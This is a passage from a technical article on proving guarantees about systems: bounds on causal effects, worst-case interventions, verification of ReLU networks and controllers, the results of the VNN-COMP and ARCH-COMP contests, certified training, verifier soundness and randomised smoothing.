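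All these ranges treat the recorded percentages as exact. With limited data, the guarantee becomes statistical. In a job-training example with 1,640 people, Bellot bounds the employment rate under training between 64.1% and 86.6%, and the 95% confidence interval widens that range to 62.2% to 88.1%.

### Automated bounding

The linear programme can quickly become too large, because a yes/no variable with k yes/no causes can respond to them in 2^(2^k) ways, which is 4 for one cause, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five. The programme may also stop being linear. If a graph has several independent hidden causes, their probabilities multiply, so the solver has to optimise a polynomial, which is much harder.

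Autobounds, a program by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues, handles this general case. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), it takes a graph, a causal query, assumptions and data, and returns sharp bounds. It uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, so it can return valid but wider bounds if it stops early. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) states that the computation such methods need can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that they may fail to converge on complex problems.

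Bellot groups variables that share hidden causes, directly or through a chain of other variables. For graphs with at most two hidden causes per group, three tests on the graph and the query determine whether one linear programme always gives the sharp bounds. In six comparisons, Bellot's software and Autobounds returned the same ranges to within rounding. For a chain of three variables in which the first two share a hidden cause, Bellot's software took about a millisecond, while Autobounds ran until its 25-second limit.

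A solver computes bounds for one dataset at a time. A general formula would be more convenient, but it can be very long. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that, with an instrument and an outcome that takes n values, a formula for the sharp bounds on the average effect needs a number of linear expressions that grows exponentially in n.

### Worst cases over many interventions

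The calculations so far concern one known action. Often, though, people respond to a decision system in ways that its designers can't list in advance. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, define an interventional robustness problem for this situation. It starts from a causal model with known tables, a fixed decision rule and a set W of variables that others may influence. The task is to find the highest probability of a bad event e that any permitted change can produce:

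$$\max_{\mathcal N'\in\mathcal I(W)}P_{\mathcal N'}(e)$$

Here 𝓘(W) contains every model that results from replacing the tables of the variables in W. It can also include models in which these variables have new parents.

For the shutdown controller, let e be the event that a fault occurs and the controller misses it, which normally has probability 1.72%. If someone can alter the vibration sensor, the worst change is to silence it during faults, which raises the probability of e to 2.8%. If they can alter the pressure sensor, the controller may miss every fault, which raises the probability to 10%.

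Wang and colleagues prove that the general problem is about as hard as finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest, which is NP-hard. They therefore compute an upper and a lower bound from a probabilistic circuit that represents the causal model and the decision rule together.

For the upper bound, the method sets the table entries of every variable in W to 1, replaces each sum over such a variable with a maximum, and evaluates the circuit once. The circuit has to branch on a variable's parents before it branches on the variable itself. The maximum may then be reached at different values of the variable in two branches that any real intervention would have to treat the same way, so the bound can be too high but never too low.

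The search for the lower bound starts with one intervention and improves one row of a table at a time until no single change helps. Every intervention it tries is permitted, so the resulting probability is a valid lower bound even if the search stops early.

The main example is an insurer that uses a classifier to predict whether a customer's medical costs will be high, based on age, driving history and make of car. A false negative is a customer with high costs for whom the classifier predicts low costs.

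| What customers can change | False negatives, at most | High costs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Make of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

When customers can change their driving history, the classifier may miss every high-cost case, because it predicts low costs for anyone whose history is "None", whatever the other inputs are. Reducing cushioning also raises the number of false negatives, because it makes injuries more expensive without changing the classifier's predictions. Cushioning isn't an input to the classifier, so a test that only perturbed the inputs would miss this risk.

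The bounds were close together on most of the networks they tested. These are the results for false negatives with one set of changes per network:

| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | 7.325% | 7.329% | 1 second |
| insurance | 32.75% | 34.33% | 4 seconds |
| win95pts | 21.63% | 21.91% | 77 seconds |
| hepar2 | 9.585% | 9.585% | 73 seconds |
| Andes | 0.140% | 0.266% | 13 minutes |

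After compilation, computing each bound took at most a few seconds. In the insurance network, six variables could change, which allows about 10³⁶ interventions. The result for Andes is less impressive than it looks, because the upper bound is almost twice the lower one.

Simpler methods can give false assurance. In a smaller insurance example, two of them would pass a classifier even though the true worst-case probability of the bad event is 12.6%, above the 10% limit. Adding up the effects of separate changes gives an estimate of 8.6%. A search that only fixes variables at constant values finds at most 6.35%, because it can't represent young drivers choosing budget cars while older ones choose luxury cars.

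### What causal questions cost

When all the tables are known, evaluating an intervention takes no more computation than an ordinary query, but evaluating a counterfactual takes more. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently, for example whether a fault that caused harm at full load would have done so at reduced load.

Probability tables don't settle such questions. Among severe faults, harm rates of 20% with load reduction and 40% without it are consistent with load reduction never causing harm. They are also consistent with load reduction causing harm in 20% of all severe faults, in cases that would otherwise have been harmless. The analyst needs a structural causal model, which specifies how each case responds to load reduction.

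The standard method builds a twin network, which contains a second copy of every variable that has causes. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened. Both share the variables without causes. The analyst enters the observations in the first copy and the intervention in the second. Han and colleagues prove that if the original graph has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. With yes/no variables, the largest table therefore grows to at most the square of its original size. At treewidth 10 it can grow from 2,048 entries to about 4.2 million, which is manageable. At treewidth 20 it can grow from 2.1 million to 4.4 trillion. In tests on random models, the average increase was smaller than the worst case.

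Sometimes the analyst has only assumptions and data and wants to prove that a conclusion holds in every causal model consistent with them. The analyst can do this by writing the assumptions and data as a list of statements about probabilities, adding the negation of the conclusion, and showing that no model satisfies the whole list. Mossé and colleagues found that deciding whether any model satisfies such a list is no harder when the statements involve interventions and counterfactuals than when they involve only ordinary probabilities.

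Their language had no summation sign, however, so a sum over 40 yes/no variables had to be written out as 1.1 trillion terms. van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz (2023), in *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*, added the sign. The problem became much harder, but still equally hard for ordinary probabilities and interventions. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, then found a case in which causal questions do appear to be harder. If statements may add probabilities but not multiply them, the complexity rises at each level:

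| Statements may contain | Ordinary probabilities | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and multiplication | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition and the summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| All three | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

Each cell shows the class for which the problem is complete, meaning that the problem is among the hardest in that class. ∃ℝ covers problems equivalent to finding real solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities, and succ-∃ℝ is the same for exponentially large systems written in compact form. NP^PP combines guessing with counting, and PSPACE contains all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem gets strictly harder along the third row only if these classes differ, as most researchers believe they do.

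Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* that specifying the graph never makes the general problem easier and can make it harder. For statements about interventions that use addition and the summation sign, it raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXPTIME. These are worst-case results, and the calculations remain easy for small graphs like the one with severity, load and harm.

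### Whether the arrows are right

A proof about an action depends on the causal arrows it assumes being correct, and data from passive observation rarely determine those arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem proves that for almost every causal model, another model produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions.

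A guarantee can depend on the direction of one arrow. Suppose the plant recorded the machine's fault severity after the operators acted, and that changing the load affects how severe a fault becomes. The arrow then runs from load to severity. The new graph fits the same records of all three variables perfectly, but the harm rate under load reduction is 18.5% instead of 12.5%. The proof that the rate stays below 15% fails, and no amount of further observation would reveal that the original arrow was wrong.

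Defenders of causal models reply that the assumptions are at least explicit. Mossé and colleagues describe causal inference as deduction from stated assumptions and data, so a critic can dispute a particular arrow. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, includes testing in the method, alongside defining and estimating causal claims. Some assumptions have consequences that observations can contradict. For instance, *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* fully describes the observations compatible with an instrument.

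Other assumptions need different evidence. The time at which the plant recorded severity can show which way that arrow points. Engineers could also run an experiment in which they reduce the load for randomly chosen faults. With about 300 such faults, they would have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 12.5% from one of 18.5%, at 95% confidence. The experiment could refute the assumption that reducing the load never causes harm if it found a rate clearly above 15.75%. A lower rate would not confirm the assumption, because reductions could still cause harm in some cases while preventing it in more.

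The reply seems right, but experiments are least available where safety matters most. Nobody would run a dangerous machine at full load during severe faults just to check an arrow in the causal graph. In such cases, analysts can rely on weaker assumptions. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) derives bounds from only the order of the variables, rather than a full graph. Analysts can also check which conclusions survive a change of graph. A limit of 20% on harm under load reduction holds whichever way the arrow between load and severity points, but a limit of 15% requires severity to come first. If other unrecorded common causes of any strength are possible, the upper bound returns to 59.25% and neither limit is proved.

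## Proving properties of a neural network

Nobody has to argue about the arrows of a neural network, because its weights define the function completely. What makes a proof difficult is the amount of computation. Since verification of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, verifiers try cheap methods first and save the expensive ones for whatever is left. Most of them follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Search for an input that violates the property.
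2. If the search fails, compute quick bounds on the output over the whole input region.
3. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, tighten them.
4. If they are still too loose, split the problem into cases and bound each case separately.

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to work through all four steps:

$$y=\max(0,\,x)-\max(0,\,x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

We want to prove that y ≤ 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x, so the property is true. We can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw one for a network with thousands of inputs.

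### Searching for a counterexample

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. Whenever a step leaves the input region, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted input.

From x = 0.2, the search climbs to x = 0.5, where the output stops rising. It finds no violation, but this does not prove that none exists. If the property had been y ≤ 0.4, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.45. From x = −0.5, the search cannot make progress because the output is flat there, so tools repeat it from many starting points.

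Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a simple but effective way to find counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, the baseline tool in the 2026 verification contest, found 1,007 counterexamples using only PGD. The winning tool found 1,182.

### Bounding the output

Interval propagation is the way to bound the output that takes the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. In the example, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1, and max(0, x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is valid but too loose. The intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same x, so the bound combines x = 1 in the first unit with x ≤ 0.5 in the second.

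Linear relaxation keeps track of such links. Let z be the input of a ReLU unit, a its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that z can take. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit can't switch and is already linear. Otherwise the verifier replaces it with three linear constraints:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph of a against z, the constraints enclose a triangle whose two lower edges follow the true function. In the example, the first unit satisfies a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the second satisfies a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Linear programming finds the largest value of a₁ − a₂ under these constraints, which is 0.75 at x = 0.5.

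Solving a linear programme for every bound takes too long on a large network. A method called CROWN uses only one line above each unit and one below it, so a graphics processor can compute the bounds with matrix multiplications. For the second unit, a₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5) is a valid lower line for any slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

$$y\le \frac{x+1}{2}-\alpha\,(x-0.5)=0.5+0.5\alpha+(0.5-\alpha)\,x$$

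With α = 0 the bound is 1, and with α = 1 it is 1.5. With α = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.75, the same as linear programming gives. The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all units together by gradient steps. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so stopping early can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The method also optimises the ranges l and u of units in the middle of the network, as Ladner and colleagues' contest report describes.

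Some tools instead use zonotopes, shapes that represent how several values depend on shared sources of uncertainty. The standard version bounds each unit's output between two parallel lines. In the example, this fixes the slope for the second unit at 0.25 and gives a bound of 0.875.

### Where relaxation stops helping

The best bound so far, 0.75, doesn't prove that y ≤ 0.6, and adjusting the lines further can't prove it either. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU unit over its range. Any method that replaces each unit separately with convex constraints must therefore allow x = 0.5, a₁ = 0.75 and a₂ = 0, although the network never produces these values together.

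A constraint on both units together can rule out this combination. For example, a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.5 holds for every input. Such constraints are called cutting planes, and α,β-CROWN, the contest winner in 2025 and 2026, generates them automatically. However, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation is guaranteed to approximate every network's maximum output within any constant factor, because that problem is NP-hard.

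The gap also depends on how the network computes its function. The same function can be written as

$$y=0.5-\max\bigl(0,\;0.5-\max(0,x)\bigr)$$

Here the inner unit lies between 0 and 1 and the outer unit between 0 and 0.5, so interval bounds alone give 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

### Splitting into cases

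For the original form of the network, we split at x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, by its lower line with slope 1, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy y ≤ 0.6, which completes the proof. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases, since using intervals alone would require splitting the region into at least five pieces.

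In branch and bound, the tool keeps a list of open cases, bounds each one, removes those it can prove and splits the others. For ReLU networks the method is complete, because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear.

Splitting the input region works well when the network has few inputs. But a small colour image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each value once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For larger networks, tools usually split the problem into cases according to whether a unit is active.

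Suppose we split on the second unit and take the case where it is active, so x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and a₂ = x − 0.5. With the old upper line for the first unit, we get y ≤ 1 − 0.5x. Over the whole region this can be as high as 1.5, at x = −1, but that input doesn't belong to this case. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound:

$$y\le 1-0.5x+\beta\,(x-0.5),\qquad \beta\ge 0$$

The extra term can't be negative in this case, so the bound stays valid, and setting β = 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.75. With one input, we could restrict x to the range from 0.5 to 1, recompute the line for the first unit and get exactly 0.5. The multiplier is useful for units deep in a network, where the condition is not a range for any single input.

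The 2026 contest shows roughly how much splitting and the other refinements contribute. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the properties that CROWN could prove alone. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN did.

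### Handing the problem to a general solver

A verifier can also translate the network into a problem for an existing solver. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Each ReLU unit becomes an either-or condition:

$$(z\le 0 \text{ and } a=0)\;\text{ or }\;(z\ge 0 \text{ and } a=z)$$

The verifier adds the opposite of the property, y > 0.6, and looks for a solution. If the first unit is inactive, y can't be positive. If only the first is active, y = x ≤ 0.5. If both are active, y = 0.5. The second can't be active alone, because that would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. No case allows y > 0.6, so the property holds. A modern solver records such conflicts so that it never explores them again. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, combines this kind of learning with bounds on the network.

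A mixed-integer programme expresses the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,\delta,\qquad a\le z-l\,(1-\delta)$$

If δ = 1, the constraints force a = z, and if δ = 0, they force a = 0. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation again. The solver usually starts from that relaxation and branches on the δ variables, so it too performs branch and bound.

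The relaxation is much tighter when the range from l to u is narrow. If we only knew that the first unit's input was between −10 and 10, the relaxation would allow a₁ to be as large as 5.25 at x = 0.5, rather than 0.75. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore computes the ranges with α-CROWN before passing the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

### From days to minutes on ACAS Xu

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to prove many properties of the ACAS Xu networks, even though each network could have up to about 10⁵¹ linear pieces. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into active and inactive cases only when repeated fixes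 fail. Many units never need splitting, so Reluplex explores only a tiny fraction of the combinations of cases.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each property. It checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 cases. In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. SuperSimple settled only half of the cases, so these networks still require splitting even though they are small.

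### What the contests measure

VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for neural network verification tools, tests every tool on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits, on rented machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a total time limit of normally six hours. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so benchmarks count equally regardless of how many problems they contain.

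Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of the previous edition. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. These are the numbers for the main track:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| First place | α,β-CROWN: 2,575 solved (95%) | α,β-CROWN: 3,164 solved (94%) |
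| Second place | NeuralSAT: 2,437 (90%) | Vibecheck: 3,108 (92%) |
| Third place | PyRAT: 2,092 (78%) | PyRAT: 2,679 (79%) |

One benchmark of small text classifiers raises these percentages. It supplies nearly a third of the 2026 problems, and the two leading tools solved it completely. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the remaining problems. Entrants also vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track and may tune their tools to them. The percentages therefore don't estimate what share of the properties an engineer might care about could be proved.

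Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG16, 17 of them with a proof, but some of these problems allow changes to only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it settled 125 of 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each. Those problems allowed every pixel to change, and their designers had removed the ones that were easy to prove or refute. Language models are far larger than all of these networks, and work on them mostly aims for probabilistic or partial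 guarantees.

### Networks that steer a machine

A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. To prove that a car keeps its distance, a verifier has to account for every position and speed the car could reach. It bounds the network's output, applies the equations of motion to the whole set of possible states, and repeats this for each time step, so any overestimate carries over into the next step.

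*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly contest for such systems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the network has to keep a safe gap for five seconds, or 50 decisions. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that it does.

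Across all benchmarks, CORA proved 14 of 23 cases, refuted seven and left two undecided. In one undecided case, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds. The simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". The proof for a cart that balances a pole covers only about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states, because CORA shrank the range of each of the four variables to 40%.

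Another benchmark uses nine small networks that advise a pilot every second to climb, descend or do neither. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten steps. The result depends on how the pilot carries out the advice:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot picks the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot picks the worst permitted acceleration |
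|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The networks are the same in both columns. At 22.5 feet per second, whether the system is safe depends entirely on the assumption about the pilot, and analyzing the networks alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

The contest also compared two controllers for a robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA proved both safe, but it took 412 seconds for the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

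### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For each training image, the basic version computes intervals for the class scores over all permitted changes to the image. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest. This trains the network to be robust and also keeps the intervals reasonably tight.

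Training on intervals alone tends to sacrifice too much accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

Here L_attack is the loss on the worst change that a search such as PGD can find, and L_interval is the loss computed from the interval bounds. A larger λ usually makes the network easier to prove robust but less accurate.

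For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved that no permitted change alters the class:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
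|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ordinary training gets well over 90% of them right. At 8/255, a change that people barely notice, the better network is over 30 percentage points less accurate than that and is provably robust on only about a third of the images. That loss of accuracy seems too large for most uses of image recognition. It may be acceptable for a controller with a few inputs, such as the robot's, which became about 180 times faster to verify.

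Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For changes of 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard-width network, but the verifier left some images undecided. If all of these were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard-width network 72.6%, so more computing time could reverse the order.

Comparisons between training methods also depend on how carefully each one was tuned. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore looks for the whole range of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, further tuning enlarged the area covered by these trade-offs by about 8% for MTL-IBP and 17% for plain interval training.

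Developers also have to train for the same property they later verify. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training and verification as parallel pipelines, and only the verification pipeline has a formal language for properties. Developers could therefore train a network for one version of a requirement and verify it against a slightly different one.

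### When a verifier is wrong

A program that implements a sound verification method can still be unsound, for example because of rounding. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so any input between −1 and 1 gives an output of 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that inputs between 0.4 and 1 always give an output of at least 0.4, when the running network would output 0 for all of them. Ordinary training rarely produces such weights, but someone could insert them on purpose.

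A verification tool can round its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down, so that rounding errors in its own calculations don't make the bounds invalid. PyRAT's developers promise this soundness only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that make verification fast. Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for tools that do this, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. The correct verdict for each program is known in advance, for example because its designers built the answer in or tested every input.

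In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware, so they published the results under two rules. The strict rule required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on the judges' machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Under the strict rule, NNV proved 190 of the 200 image problems in one benchmark and came first. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score dropped to zero.

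A false proof can also go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests for this by hiding counterexamples where projected gradient descent (PGD) is unlikely to find them. All 50 problems in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, yet CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. The strict rule gave both tools full points for these answers. With the tolerance, their totals of wrong answers rose by 18 and 12.

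The judges deduct 150 points for each wrong answer they detect. On the text classifiers in 2026, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems correctly but 86 wrongly, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero. On that year's SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 problems but got the other one wrong, so it lost to Vibecheck, which solved 53.

Some wrong answers are false alarms rather than false assurances. A new tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. Users can easily detect this kind of false alarm by running the network on the reported input, but they have no such quick test for a false proof unless the tool also provides a record of how it reached the proof.

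Proof certificates are such records. For the example, a certificate would list three cases, each with the assumption y ≥ 0.6:

| Case | What follows | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0 | 0.6 ≤ 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | y = x ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 ≤ 0.5 |
| x ≥ 0.5 | y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 | 0.6 ≤ 0.5 |

A separate program checks that the cases cover every input and that each contradiction follows. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement such as 0.6 ≤ 0.5. The verifier may need hours to find the cases and weights, but for linear constraints the checker only has to multiply and add. The checker can use exact fractions, and it is small enough for people to verify.

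Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for proofs from Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They expect it to help bring neural network verifiers into interactive theorem provers, which mathematicians and engineers use to write machine-checked proofs. A certificate can become very long, since it needs an entry for every case the verifier considered. If it treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, it also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed version. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

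## Probabilistic and partial guarantees for large networks

Branch and bound proves a property only after settling every case, and a network with billions of weights has too many cases to settle. For transformers, exact verification can even be undecidable. Engineers who need a guarantee for such a network have to accept a weaker one. It may apply to a modified version of the network, hold only with a stated level of confidence, or cover an average over inputs instead of each input.

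### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing protects against an attacker who makes small changes to an input. It only needs to run the network, so it works at any size. From the original classifier f, it builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P(f(x+\varepsilon)=c),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

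Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each component. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g returns the same class for every input within a distance R of x, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the components.

For two classes, we can derive the radius by considering the worst case. Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, and we know nothing else about f. If an attacker moves x by a distance R, all the noisy copies shift by the same distance in the same direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and the shift moves the copies from the A side towards the other side.

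In that direction the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A share p of the copies therefore lies on the A side if the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker reduces this distance by R, so the share of class A is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A keeps its majority while this share exceeds 1/2, which gives a radius of

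$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. This radius covers a change of about 0.02 to every value at once in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. *Position* (2025) gives the general formula for more than two classes, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula reduces to the one above.

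Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence bound. If all 200 noisy copies of an input fall in class A, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.985. For σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to 1.09. If they run 100,000 copies, 500 times as many, and all fall in class A, the radius rises only to 2.01.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares such certificates with actual attacks. In every test, the smoothed detector resisted the attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to the small sample of 200. Part of the gap could also be because the attacks were designed against a different model, or because the comparison counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before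 the attack.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. Suppose f classifies a sensor reading as "normal" everywhere except between 0.30 and 0.31, where it returns "fault". At a reading of 0.295, with σ = 0.5, the probability that the noisy reading falls in that band is only 0.008. So p is 0.992 and the certified radius is 1.2, although f changes its answer after a move of 0.005. g never returns "fault". That is an improvement if the band was a mistake, but if the band marked a real fault, g fails to detect it. Engineers also have to deploy g rather than f, which means running f many times for each input.

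*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* extends randomized smoothing to explanations that highlight the pixels behind a decision. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotated images, discrete changes and poisoned training data. It also cites evidence that smoothing moves the boundaries between classes and so reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others.

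*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Its distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so a radius of 1 allows one of the 3,072 values to change completely. All the figures here use uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ordinary training | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
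| Sampling, training on noisy images | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

With ordinary training, a network classifies noisy images no better than guessing among ten classes, because its training included none. Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise from that. This is nearly ten times faster than sampling, but the resulting figures are guarantees about the real network only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

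Even a sound certificate covers only the changes it is defined for. An attacker who rotates an image or puts a sticker on a road sign can easily exceed a radius of 1.16. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

### Bounds from sampling

At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is how 3,000 trials gave the earlier bound of 0.1%. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million such trials, and even then a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

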